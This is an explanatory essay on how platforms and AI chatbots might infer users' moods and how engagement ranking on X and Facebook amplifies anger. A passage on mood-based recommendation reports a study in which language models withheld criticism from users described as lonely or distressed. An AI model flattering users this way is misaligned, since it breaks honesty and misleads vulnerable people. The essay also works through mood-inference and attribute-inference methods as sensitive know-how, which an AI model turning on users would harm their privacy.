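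*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared participants' own emotion labels for customer-service chats with those of outside annotators. Agreement averaged 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Participants sometimes reported that none of the available labels fitted what they felt, but the annotators never reported this.

Reaction buttons let users pick the emotion themselves, so when someone taps Facebook's angry face, the system can record "angry" without any model. But the tap is public, and it records what the person chose to show. A laughing face under a politician's post may well express contempt, and a heart under a cousin's wedding photograph may only be polite. Most people who feel something while scrolling don't tap a reaction, which is one reason to look for clues in their viewing history instead.

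### Conversations with AI assistants

People tell AI assistants about their break-ups, bosses and medical results, the kind of personally significant material that El-Tawil and colleagues' models read best. Assistants can also ask questions. In *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish passive assessment, where a model analyses what someone has already written, from active assessment, where it interviews them. In one study they review, the results of GPT-4's personality interviews correlated with standard questionnaires at up to 0.443. A company can choose someone's next video with less accuracy than high-stakes decisions require. For those decisions, Li, Chen and colleagues judge that language models cannot yet replace validated tests or clinical judgement, though they can be useful aids under controlled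 conditions.

Meta already uses such conversations commercially. In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December, in most regions, it would use people's text and voice exchanges with its AI features to personalise the posts, reels and advertisements they see. More than a billion people were using Meta AI each month. The announcement gives the example of an interest in hiking, where someone who chats about it may start seeing hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots. It does not mention estimating feelings.

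Meta says it does not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people advertisements. The list does not include grief, loneliness or heartbreak, although Meta might treat some conversations about them as health conversations. The promise covers only advertisements, while the new personalisation also covers posts and reels.

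Nusca (2025) reported in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* that users can adjust their advertising preferences but cannot opt out of this use. Naidu (2025) found in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's revised privacy policy also covers what other people tell the assistant about a user, so a man who asks Meta AI how to cheer up his sister may be adding to Facebook's data about her.

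None of this shows that Meta infers moods from chats. But the company has the data to do so, and a ranking model might pick up some of the same information without being designed to. For example, if people who have just discussed a break-up tend to watch certain videos for longer, the model can learn that pattern without a variable for sadness.

### A chatbot that watches the reader

*Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) is a research prototype that connects a chatbot to a webcam so that the chatbot can change its answer while the user is still reading it. The software estimates probabilities for seven categories, such as anger, surprise and neutral, from the user's face. It then converts these into four states that matter more in a lesson: engaged, confused, frustrated and bored.

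Since faces are such noisy evidence, Aura does not act on a single frame. It keeps a running probability for each state and updates it with every reading:

new b(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

Here b(s) is the current probability that the user is in state *s*. T is the chance that the user moves from *s* to *s′* after the chatbot's last action *a*, and O is the chance of getting the camera reading *o* from someone in state *s′*. Suppose the predicted chance that the user is confused is 20 per cent. If the next reading is three times as likely to come from a confused person as from someone who is not confused, that chance rises to 43 per cent.

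Aura then picks the action with the highest expected long-term reward, where engagement increases the reward and the other three states reduce it. It can offer an analogy, give an example, respond sympathetically, summarise, use simpler words or carry on as before. Each change of style uses a small set of extra weights for the language model Llama 3, which the software can swap between sentences in less than ten milliseconds.

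Twenty people used Aura, plain Llama 3 and GPT-4o to learn the differences between things that are easy to confuse. They spent an average of 73 seconds with Aura, compared with 100 for Llama 3 and 93 for GPT-4o, and 11 of the 20 liked Aura best. They scored about 90 per cent on the test questions with all three. They felt they had learned more from Aura than from Llama 3, but the overall difference between the three systems on that measure was not statistically significant.

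The experiment cannot show that reading faces caused the improvement, because it had no condition in which Aura switched styles at random. Shorter, simpler answers might have saved as much time even then. The chatbot's assumptions about how users' states change also came from 24,929 imaginary sessions written by GPT-4o, not from observations of real people.

The participants knew about the camera, but when the researchers asked, none had noticed any chatbot adapting its behaviour. Schuchert and Holz count this as a success because it means the changes were smooth. It also means people may be unable to tell when software is responding to their faces, even after someone has explained the technology to them.

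A recommender could use a loop similar to Aura's to choose videos instead of words. Hu, Chen and Hu (2025), in *Emotion-Driven Personalized Recommendation for AI-Generated Content*, describe a recommender that combines face, voice and text into a profile of the user's emotion and intention, then ranks content by how closely it matches that profile. They report 92.6 per cent accuracy in recognition and a 15.2 per cent increase in engagement time. These results are weak evidence that the method works on real people, because one of their datasets consists of scenes from the sitcom *Friends*, in which actors play the emotions, and their own data came from simulated interactions. They also don't say who took part in the test that produced the engagement figure.

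### Why inaccurate readings can still pay

Software this unreliable can still do a lot of harm. A company that wants more viewing time can use a signal that may be wrong about individuals, as long as it picks out people who respond differently on average.

Imagine a platform with 100 million users, 20 million of whom are feeling low one evening. Its software flags 60 per cent of the people who are low, and wrongly flags 30 per cent of everyone else. The platform shows flagged users more melancholy videos, which keep low users watching for two extra minutes and make the others leave half a minute early. All these numbers are invented. The average change in viewing time is

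(share low × share flagged × minutes gained) − (share not low × share flagged × minutes lost)

= (0.2 × 0.6 × 2) − (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.12 minutes

or about seven seconds per user. Without the signal, showing the same videos to everyone would gain nothing, because the two effects would cancel out.

No user would notice a difference of seven seconds, but a large platform can measure it. If viewing times have a standard deviation of 40 minutes, an experiment with five million people in each group could estimate the difference with a standard error of about 1.5 seconds. Accuracy still matters to the company, since the scheme would lose viewing time overall if each false alarm reduced viewing by more than a minute. But the software doesn't have to identify the emotion correctly. If it were actually detecting tiredness, and tired people also stayed longer when shown melancholy videos, viewing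 time would still rise.

In this example, the software flags 36 million people and is wrong about 24 million of them. Engineers who looked only at average viewing time would keep using it.

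## Where understanding content ends and inferring a person's feelings begins

Labeling a clip as saddening seems very different from flagging a viewer as sad, and companies rely on that difference when they talk about privacy. The New York Times did so in 2019. According to Poynter (2019), its advertising staff had asked volunteer readers which of 18 emotions they felt while reading a sample of articles, then used the answers to build software that labels each new story. Advertisers could buy space beside stories likely to make readers feel adventurous or nostalgic, for example. The software did not use readers' browsing history. "It's not personal, it's contextual," the paper's Allison Murphy said, as reported in MediaPost's *'New York Times' Newfront Touts New Ad Targets, Food Festival*.

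That was a fair description of the labels. Whether it stays fair depends on what a company combines them with.

### What each model needs to know

A content model, g(x), sees only the item *x*, like the video models trained on VCE.

A personal response model, h(x, u), predicts how user *u* will react to item *x*. The reaction can be a feeling or an action, so X's sixty predictions per post come from a model of this kind. If the woman whose father died in March has skipped every hospital scene since then, h can predict that she will skip this one too.

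A state model, s(u, t), makes an emotional inference about user *u* at time *t*, whatever the app shows her next.

| Model | What it uses | What it can reveal | What a company can honestly claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, g(x) | The item, plus labels from other people | How viewers in general tend to feel | "We made this label without any data about you" |
| Personal response, h(x, u) | The item and the user's history | Tastes and sore points | "We use your history to predict your reactions" |
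| State, s(u, t) | The user's recent data | How she probably feels now | "We estimate your mood, and here is what we do with it" |

The claim for g(x) covers only how the company made the label. An advertiser that buys space only beside sad articles still knows that anyone who clicks has just been reading one. People who sell such labels also tend to forget that the labels describe an average across readers. In Think with Google's *How The New York Times’s subscriber-first mindset unlocks opportunities for advertisers*, the Times describes placing a museum's advertisements on articles tagged "boredom" to counter readers' "feelings of boredom", though some of those readers were presumably interested in what they were reading.

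Poynter mentions that ESPN, the sports broadcaster, could choose advertisements according to whether a fan's team was winning or losing. The score is public and isn't about any particular fan, but once ESPN knows which team a fan supports, it can make a decent guess at his mood.

### Four sad clips

A video app can make the same inference using only content labels and a record of what people finish. Suppose 20 per cent of users are in a low mood on a given evening. They finish a clip tagged "sad" with probability 0.6, and everyone else with probability 0.3. (The numbers are invented, but a platform could estimate real ones by asking a few thousand users how they felt and looking up what they had watched.) One user finishes four sad clips in a row.

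It is easiest to work in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. The starting odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Bayes' rule multiplies them, for each finished clip, by the ratio of the two finishing probabilities:

odds after four clips = 0.25 × (0.6 / 0.3)⁴ = 0.25 × 16 = 4

Odds of 4 are a probability of 4 / 5, so the chance that this user is in a low mood has risen from 20 to 80 per cent. Joining the labels to the viewing log was enough to turn g(x) into s(u, t). The content model used no data about the user, and the app needed no camera or microphone.

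The calculation assumes that the four clips are independent evidence, meaning that among people in the same mood, finishing one sad clip doesn't make finishing the next more likely. That is rarely true, because some people just like sad films. If a quarter of users are fans who finish 90 per cent of sad clips in any mood, while the rest finish 50 per cent when low and 10 per cent otherwise, the average completion rates are still 0.6 and 0.3. But someone who finishes all four clips is now probably a fan, and the chance that they are in a low mood is 24 per cent, barely above the starting estimate.

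Skipped clips and wrong tags also weaken the result. The app has to count the sad clips a user skipped, and if she finished four and skipped two, the original 80 per cent falls to 57. The tags can be wrong because content models often make mistakes. If three in ten clips tagged "sad" are not sad, and people finish those 45 per cent of the time in any mood, four finished clips with none skipped give 63 per cent.

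Platforms already have the viewing history needed to address the problem of the fans, though. A few months of it lets the app identify them and tell whether tonight's viewing is unusual for a particular person. For anyone who isn't a fan, each finished sad clip now multiplies the odds of a low mood by five, so two clips raise the chance from 20 to 86 per cent.

### What viewing and listening records give away

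Real signals are much weaker than that. *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health* (Kelly and Sharot, 2024) had people rate their mood, browse the web freely and then share their browsing history, which was scored for negative language using a word list. People in a worse mood went on to read more negative pages. In the study with 400 mood ratings, the correlation was about 0.1, so mood accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in how negative the pages were. If both measures follow bell curves, a person whose session was among the most negative fifth would have about a 24 per cent chance of being in the lowest fifth for mood, compared with 20 per cent if nothing were known about the session.

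*Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms* (Kelly, Chi and colleagues, 2026) draws on 111 million screenshots collected from 145 adults over a year, one every five seconds while the phone was in use. A content model scored each image for valence and arousal, and participants filled in depression and anxiety questionnaires every two weeks. This is about as close as published research comes to the four-clips calculation, because the model scored what was on the screen without any information about the phone's owner, and the researchers then examined what the scores revealed about that person.

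People who saw more negative content on their screens than others did were not more depressed. But when the content on someone's screen was more negative than usual for them, their next depression score tended to be higher, particularly if the content was also low in arousal. This is what the example with the fans would suggest.

The effect was small, at 0.36 points on a 60-point depression scale for each unit of valence, and the spread between people was nearly five times that average. If the effects follow a bell curve, the relationship was reversed for about two people in five, so a platform that applied the average to everyone would misjudge many of them. The effect may have been small partly because the content model's valence scores for screenshots agreed only modestly with people's scores (0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

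Researchers have had more success detecting depression than passing moods, perhaps because depression lasts long enough to show in someone's online activity. For *Detecting Individuals with Depressive Disorder from Personal Google Search and YouTube History* (2020), Zhang, Acharyya and colleagues recruited 212 students at one American college, 99 of whom scored 15 or more on a standard depression questionnaire. A language model turned every search and video title into a list of numbers, and a second program sorted these into topics, none of which anyone labelled as sad. The researchers then estimated, for each student, how far activity in one topic tended to set off activity in another, and trained a classifier on those estimates.

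The best version of the classifier, which used ten topics and six months of history, ranked a randomly chosen depressed student as more likely to be depressed than a randomly chosen healthy one about 81 per cent of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the team tried hundreds of combinations of settings and reported the best result without confirming it on a separate group of students. The classifier caught 82 per cent of the depressed students and wrongly flagged 21 per cent of the others. Nearly half the sample was depressed. At those rates, on a platform where 7 per cent of users were depressed, fewer than one flag in four would be correct.

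Most other evidence of this kind is weaker. Choi, Pyun and colleagues (2024) linked violent videos to stress and depression in *Exploring the relationship between YouTube video characteristics and a viewer’s mental health*, but they studied only 37 people. Their software estimated the average chance of violence in a video at 33 per cent, which seems high for ordinary YouTube viewing. They also report in the abstract that distressed people watched darker videos, but that result was not statistically significant.

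*Tag2Risk* (2020) compared wellbeing scores with listening histories from Last.fm, a site that logs what people play. According to *How Much do Lyrics Matter?* (2021), the study found that people at risk of depression listened to more music that other users had tagged as sad, and to more dream-pop and indie-pop. A follow-up described in *Lyrically Speaking* (2024) found that they also relied more on music and kept replaying the same songs, a habit that a streaming service can measure without emotion tags. These are differences between groups, and many people who like dream-pop are contented.

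### Mood with no label

Many recommenders represent each user and each item as a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding, and predict engagement from how well the two lists match. Imagine lists of only two numbers. A sad clip has the vector v = (0, 1), and a user starts the evening at u = (1, −1). The predicted chance that she finishes the clip is

p = sigmoid(u · v) = sigmoid(1 × 0 + (−1) × 1) = 0.27

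When she finishes it, the software moves her vector towards the clip's, by an amount that depends on how surprising the finish was:

new u = u + (1 − p) × v

After four finished clips, the second number in her vector has risen from −1 to about 1.05, and the predicted chance that she finishes another is 0.74. The software has done much the same thing as the Bayesian calculation without a tag, a prior or any variable for mood. The second number might reflect sadness, or she might have discovered that she likes hospital dramas. (Real vectors have many more numbers, and anything like mood would be spread across them.)

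Some researchers build such systems on purpose. Hasan and Bunescu describe a music recommender that represents emotion only as four running averages of keystrokes, key-hold time, mouse clicks and button-hold time. It stores these with each track the user picks and later suggests tracks picked when the averages were similar, so nobody has to decide whether fast typing means anger or time pressure.

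An audit of TikTok suggests how much a feed can be shaped by behaviour alone. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) ran 30 automated accounts for a week in January 2026. All of them searched for mental-health topics on the first day. For accounts that then watched mental-health videos for an extra 25 seconds, such videos came to make up about 45 per cent of the feed. For accounts that skipped them or watched everything equally, the share was 11 to 20 per cent. Whether an account had first searched for "I feel depressed and lonely" or "depression help" made little difference to how many mental-health videos it received, though the second search brought more supportive material.

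The accounts in the audit were software, so they had no feelings to detect. TikTok's system showed them what it would show a distressed person because they behaved like one. The audit can't show whether TikTok also estimates mood internally, but the results can be explained without it.

Someone with access to a user's vector might be able to infer her mood from it, as privacy researchers have done with other personal facts. *RAID* (2025) describes the usual method, in which an attacker obtains the vectors, learns a private attribute for some of the users, and trains a simple classifier to predict it for the rest. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites a study that inferred gender from ratings after only a small set of users had disclosed theirs. Mood is harder to infer because it changes. A vector that the company updates once a week would blur it, but one that changes within a session might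 still reveal it.

A recommender could also choose items to test a user's mood. *Recommending with an Agenda* (2013) proposed an attack in which the system picks which items to ask a user to rate so that the answers reveal a private attribute as quickly as possible. To infer mood, a system could show clips that low and contented people treat very differently, and the user would see what looked like an ordinary feed. A clip that both groups finish half the time would reveal nothing about mood, while each sad clip finished in the earlier example doubles the odds that the user is low.

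### Whether a line can hold

Murphy's position, put generally, is that labelling content is harmless until someone joins the labels to a profile. This is right about the labels themselves, and a publisher can keep a promise not to join them, since it would have to go out of its way to attach emotion labels to named readers. The same promise is less reassuring from a platform, because a personalised video app already keeps a log of what each person watches and can join it to the labels with one database query.

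Engineers can tell predictions based on lasting taste from those based on something temporary by measuring how much they change with recent behaviour. If a model predicts that someone will enjoy a cookery video because she has watched them for years, the prediction would be the same on a good day or a bad one. If the prediction changes with her last twenty minutes of behaviour, the model is picking up something temporary, possibly her mood. The contrary view is that the line between understanding content and inferring feelings is unworkable, since every personalised feed predicts reactions. The vectors lend this some support, because the mathematics has no step at which taste turns into mood, but engineers can still measure the difference.

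So it seems better to judge a system by what it does with information about a person than by what its makers call the model. One test is whether it *computes* an estimate of her feelings, which the four-clips calculation does and the Times's labels don't. Testing a learned vector takes an experiment. Researchers could ask volunteers how they feel at various times, then check whether a simple classifier predicts their answers better from their current vectors than from their long-term averages. If it does, the system holds an estimate of mood, whether or not anyone intended it to.

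It also matters whether the company stores the estimate. An 80 per cent guess that disappears when the app closes is a small intrusion, but a year of stored guesses could amount to a record of someone's depressive episodes, including ones they never mentioned to a doctor.

A service can also use a person's inferred feelings to decide when to show her something. Playing melancholy songs to someone who has always liked them only uses her taste, but holding back an advertisement until an evening when she seems low uses her emotional state, even if everyone gets the same advertisement.

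The last check is whether she can inspect and correct the estimate. Platforms offer explanations of why a post appeared, but Jamie and colleagues cite research showing that these often misstate the behaviour behind a recommendation. A download of her data would not be enough either if it contained only 200 unlabelled numbers.

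## How emotional reactions enter the ranking, and what that selects for

An estimate of a user's feelings affects what she sees only when the software uses it to order her feed. A designer can make emotion an input, so that the system recommends items to suit the mood she seems to be in, or an objective, so that it favours items expected to make her feel a certain way. Emotion can also affect the ranking without any such decision. If anger makes people reply, a formula that rewards replies will also favour posts that make people angry.

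### Recommending for a mood

Hasan and Bunescu set out a general design for recommenders that use feelings as an input. For example, suppose a woman opens a music app after a bad day at work.

The app begins by modelling her state from whatever data it has, such as skipped tracks, recent searches, things she has typed or a mood she picked from a menu. Suppose it places her at −0.6 for valence and −0.4 for arousal, on scales from −1 to 1, which means unhappy and subdued. It has already given every song coordinates on the same scales, using the sound, the lyrics and listeners' reviews. It then retrieves candidates in the ordinary way, for instance by finding what people with similar histories play, and uses the feelings only to re-rank them. One simple rule for the re-ranking would be

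score = usual score − 0.3 × distance from the song to a target feeling

The table shows what this does to three songs. All the numbers are invented.

| Song | Valence, arousal | Usual score | Score if the target is her present mood | Score if the target is calm contentment (0.4, −0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lament | −0.7, −0.5 | 0.50 | **0.46** | 0.17 |
| Lullaby | 0.5, −0.6 | 0.45 | 0.11 | **0.38** |
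| Dance track | 0.8, 0.8 | **0.60** | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Without the emotional step, she gets the dance track. From the same inference about her mood, an app that matches moods plays the lament, while an app with a rule to soothe people in low moods plays the lullaby. Hasan and Bunescu's examples include both matching a mood and changing it, with nostalgic films for lonely viewers and amusing content for sad ones. Instead of choosing a target itself, a company can let the software learn which one produces the most listening, and the estimate of her mood then helps to increase engagement.

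Hasan and Bunescu found that the vast majority of published "affective" recommender systems infer users' attitudes toward products, mostly from reviews, rather than how users feel at the moment. If a customer praises a laptop's weight and complains about its battery, for example, the shop recommends light laptops with longer battery life.

Information about a user's mood can also change a language model's responses. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the seven models tested were more likely to withhold criticism of a user's actions or opinions when told how the user had been feeling, especially if the user was lonely or distressed.

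### Making a feeling the objective

A feed can pursue a feeling without knowing anyone's mood. The designer adds a term to the ranking sum:

score = engagement score + λ × predicted feeling

Here λ sets how much the predicted emotion counts relative to the usual engagement predictions. In the earlier example of a neighbour's garden photograph and a rant about parking, the rant won by 0.55 to 0.29. Suppose a content model predicts a valence of 0.6 for the garden and −0.5 for the rant. With λ at 0.3, the garden wins by 0.47 to 0.40. If the designer maximises excitement instead, and the predicted arousal is 0.1 for the garden and 0.7 for the rant, the rant wins by 0.76 to 0.32. Arousal is high in both delight and fury, so a feed designed to favour exciting content will include some of each.

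The closest match to this in Hasan and Bunescu's survey is the serendipity recommender, which is designed to surprise users pleasantly. It needs to aim for both pleasantness and surprise, because a system that maximised surprise alone could recommend anything odd enough.

Ranking by pleasantness would push down a friend's post about her father's death, even though most people would want to see it. Ranking by a predicted feeling also tends to promote the predictor's mistakes, because the highest-scoring clips out of several thousand include those the model has most overrated.

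### Anger in Twitter's ranking

An audit by Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement ranking favoured anger more than any other emotion they measured. The anger expressed in tweets was 0.47 standard deviations higher in the ranked feed than in a feed of the latest tweets from followed accounts, and the anger readers felt was 0.27 higher. Among political tweets, the differences were 0.75 and 0.37. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24.

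Readers reported more of all four emotions under engagement ranking, including happiness, which rose by 0.12. The researchers had predicted that readers would be happier but less angry, because platforms test whether their algorithms keep people coming back. Engagement ranking seems to select for posts that get some kind of emotional reaction, and for anger much more than the other emotions.

When Milli and colleagues reordered the same tweets by whether users said they wanted more like them, anger fell and happiness rose. But the calmer feed contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, and about as much hostility towards those opponents as before. People asked for less abuse of their own side. (There were only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with thousands of candidates might do better.)

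The audit covers two weeks in February 2023, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also does not examine how the ranking formula works internally, so it shows that something in the formula favoured anger, but not which of the predicted actions was responsible.

### Replies and the values people say they hold

Replies may be the main way emotional reactions enter the ranking. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's For You feed and the posts available from accounts they followed. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and pleasure.

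A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the ranked feed. They compared the result with what users said they cared about, using a rank correlation, where 1 means the two lists are in the same order and −1 means the order is reversed.

| Compared with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
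|---|---|---|
| Posts available from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts the algorithm favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People follow accounts that share their values, and they like and repost posts that reflect those values. Among posts from those same accounts, the algorithm tended to rank posts that conflicted with those values higher. A replication again found a clear gap between the parties, at −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. It is fairly safe to say that the ranking suited Democrats' values less well than Republicans', but it is unclear whether it ran against Republicans' values at all.

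Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which users reply to posts that offend their values, the system learns to expect more replies, and it shows them more such posts. Only 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagements were replies, which sounds too few to matter until the weights come in. Suppose that every other engagement was a like, and that the model's predictions match how often people act. At the ten-to-one ratio in X's August 2026 code, replies would supply

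(6.8 × 10) / (6.8 × 10 + 93.2) = 42 per cent

of the points. Epstein and colleagues cite a ratio of up to 27 to one, which would make it 66 per cent. That ratio comes from code that Twitter released in 2023, and their data come from late 2024, when the weights may have been different.

The evidence for this loop is much weaker than the evidence for the mismatch. The engagement data contain 961 labelled actions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions, divided between two parties, are replies. Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs a causal test. They also measured values rather than feelings, so someone who replies to a post that clashes with her values may be furious or may be asking a polite question. Milli and colleagues measured anger but did not trace it to replies, so neither study follows the whole path from anger to reply to ranking.

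The paper doesn't show that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, although Stanford HAI's article about it makes that claim. Likes and reposts, which make up most of the engagement, suggest the opposite.

The party gap may also have a simpler cause than Democrats' anger. The algorithm favoured posts that expressed rule-following, societal security and tradition, and demoted those that expressed caring and dependability. If Republicans value tradition more, a feed that ranked posts this way for everyone would suit them better. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues found in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King’s Court* that right-leaning accounts reached wider audiences in Twitter's algorithmic feeds even before the company became X. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Ziv Epstein said the difference might come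 from the mix of content or from how partisans react, and declined to speculate further.

### What X changed

X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, responded in a post. He wrote that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get attention). He said the company had known that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". This is the best available evidence for the link that the two studies leave open, because Bier had access to the company's data.

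Bier also said that X no longer favours replies in that way. He said that in July 2026 X gave the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude.

The published code supports part of this. According to JOPR, X raises the usual reply weight from 5 to 20. The increase applies only to original posts by people who follow the viewer and whom the viewer follows back, so strangers' posts keep the weight of 5.

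In the garden example, a fourfold increase would raise the invented reply weight from 10 to 40. If the gardener is a mutual follow and the ranter is a stranger, the garden's score rises from 0.29 to 0.59 and passes the rant's, which stays the same even without X's usual discount for strangers. If the ranter is also a mutual follow, the rant's score rises to 2.35 and it ranks first. The change should therefore reduce quarrels with strangers by crowding them out, but it could make quarrels between friends more prominent.

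Nobody outside X has published a test of Bier's tenfold figure. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reports that when he announced the change in July, he called it "a small tweak" and said the old system had made replies feel like a battleground among strangers. *Twitter thoughts for you* counted the first 300 items in one user's feed and found that the share of posts from followed accounts rose from 27 to 37 per cent. That is consistent with more friends and fewer strangers, but the count did not measure how angry the posts were.

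X has kept adjusting its ranking since. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, user Mick's reading of the code from December 2026, describes labels for posts that fish for replies. X says predicted replies to these posts no longer count towards their rank, though Mick could not confirm that the final switch is on. The code also contains a 70 per cent cut for strangers' posts that attract unusually many reposts or link clicks relative to likes. X calls this measure "negativity" and has left it off.

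### Facebook's angry button

In 2016, Facebook added buttons for love, laughter, surprise, sadness and anger alongside the like button. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in The Washington Post in October 2021, using leaked internal documents, that from 2017 the ranking treated each of these reactions, including anger, as worth five likes. Facebook reasoned that posts with many reactions kept people engaged.

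In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. The company lowered the angry reaction's weight in the ranking in steps and set it to zero in September 2020, while making love and sad reactions worth two likes each. Its researchers then found that users saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were no less active on Facebook.

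That last result is some evidence against the idea that platforms need anger to keep people online, but it concerns only one button. An angry user could still comment on the post or share it, and both actions still counted toward its ranking.

### What creators learn

A ranking formula also affects what people write. The neighbour who posts garden photographs may notice that her one complaint about parking reached ten times as many people. She can conclude that complaints reach more people without knowing anything about the formula's weights, but people who post for a living study them. X released its weights on 13 August 2026. Four days later, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) listed them for social media managers, including 20 points for a copied link and about 5 for a reply.

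A small model shows how far this could go. Suppose that 10 per cent of posts are rants, that a rant reaches 1.5 times as many people as any other post, and that each month creators shift their output in proportion to the reach they got. The odds that a post is a rant grow by a factor of 1.5 a month:

odds after five months = (0.1 / 0.9) × 1.5⁵ = 0.84

So 46 per cent of posts are now rants, although the ranking formula has not changed. Real creators respond much less than this, because most post about things they care about and some would rather lose readers than rant.

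William Brady and colleagues, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. People whose outraged tweets had received more likes and shares later expressed more outrage. This feedback came from other users, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, but ranking determines how many people see a tweet and can react to it.

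Political parties have described the same pressure. In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported on an internal Facebook document about a 2018 change that gave more weight to comments and shares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative. This is a single team's estimate, and a party has reasons to blame Facebook for its own tone.

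Such shifts make audits harder to interpret. In the model above, a chronological feed would also be 46 per cent rants after five months, so a researcher who used it as the neutral baseline would miss most of the ranking's effect. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that, over time, the algorithm also influences whom people choose to follow. Their figures for anger could therefore understate the long-run effect.

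### From amplified to intended

An outsider with a browser extension can check whether a feed amplifies anger by comparing two lists of posts. Such an audit can't show whether the company intends this, which depends on what people there knew and wanted. The results would be the same if the company hadn't noticed the effect of its ranking weights, had noticed and accepted it to get more replies, or had wanted users to be angry.

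A large weight on an action doesn't prove that a platform wants to encourage it, because rare actions need large weights to affect the ranking at all. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) cites X's figure that reports are on average more than a thousand times less likely than likes. Replies are also rarer than likes, so an engineer could give them ten times the weight without wanting to promote arguments.

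Internal records are better evidence, and what has come out suggests that companies knew about the effects of their ranking formulas but did not seek them. Facebook's staff had data linking angry reactions to bad content in 2019, but the company did not cut the reaction's weight to zero until late 2020. Bier says that X knew about the angry replies before it changed the formula. Neither account shows anyone setting out to enrage users. But a company that knows what a weight does and keeps it cannot fully defend the effect as unintended, and it is fair to ask how long the company waited to act.

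Platforms can reasonably argue that engagement usually reflects interest. Likes and reposts matched people's values in Epstein and colleagues' data, and Milli and colleagues' participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and those who switched to the algorithmic feed engaged more. This shows that the ranking didn't make them lose interest, but it doesn't prove that they were better off, because the system was built to raise engagement.

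Anger can be a form of interest, too. Someone who replies furiously to news of a hospital closing may be very glad to have heard about it. Users can also object to a post by tapping "not interested", and the predicted chance of that tap has a large negative weight in the ranking. The Knight First Amendment Institute counted this in favour of Twitter's 2023 formula because it lets people improve their own feeds. X raised the penalty from 43.2 points in August 2026 to 55.7 in December, according to Mick.

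People can want something and still wish they didn't. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with those based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more, but afterwards they felt that their time had been less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) likewise distinguished the posts that draw engagement from the posts a good feed should put first. When users in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* ranked their feeds by values they had chosen, the new order was uncorrelated with the engagement-based order.

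Companies have a commercial reason to care about this difference. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that adding users' survey answers to the ranking can improve retention. Many platforms already do this, but engagement still determines most of the order because few users answer surveys, while everyone clicks.

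## Whether a feed can change how people feel

An audit of the posts near the top of a feed shows what the ranking favours. To learn whether the feed changes how people feel, researchers have to alter it for a randomly chosen group and compare that group's emotions with those of people whose feed was left alone. Outsiders can seldom do this because the platforms control the ranking. The most famous attempt was made inside Facebook.

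### A week of edited Facebook feeds

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes a test on 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. For a week in January 2012, software hid some of their friends' emotional posts, positive ones for some users and negative ones for others. Each of these posts had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being hidden, depending on the user's ID number, and a hidden post might appear the next time the user opened the feed.

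Hiding posts changes a feed whatever their emotional content, so each experimental group had its own control group, whose feeds lost posts at random. About 47 per cent of posts contained a positive word and 22 per cent a negative one. A feed that lost a tenth of its positive posts therefore lost about 4.7 per cent of all its posts, and the matching control feed lost the same share at random.

The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own writing. The changes below are relative to the control group, in percentage points of all words written.

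| Posts hidden | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 |

All four changes are in the direction emotional contagion predicts, and all are tiny. A fall of 0.1 percentage points means one fewer positive word per thousand. Participants wrote roughly 200 words each that week, so this is about one fewer positive word for every five people.

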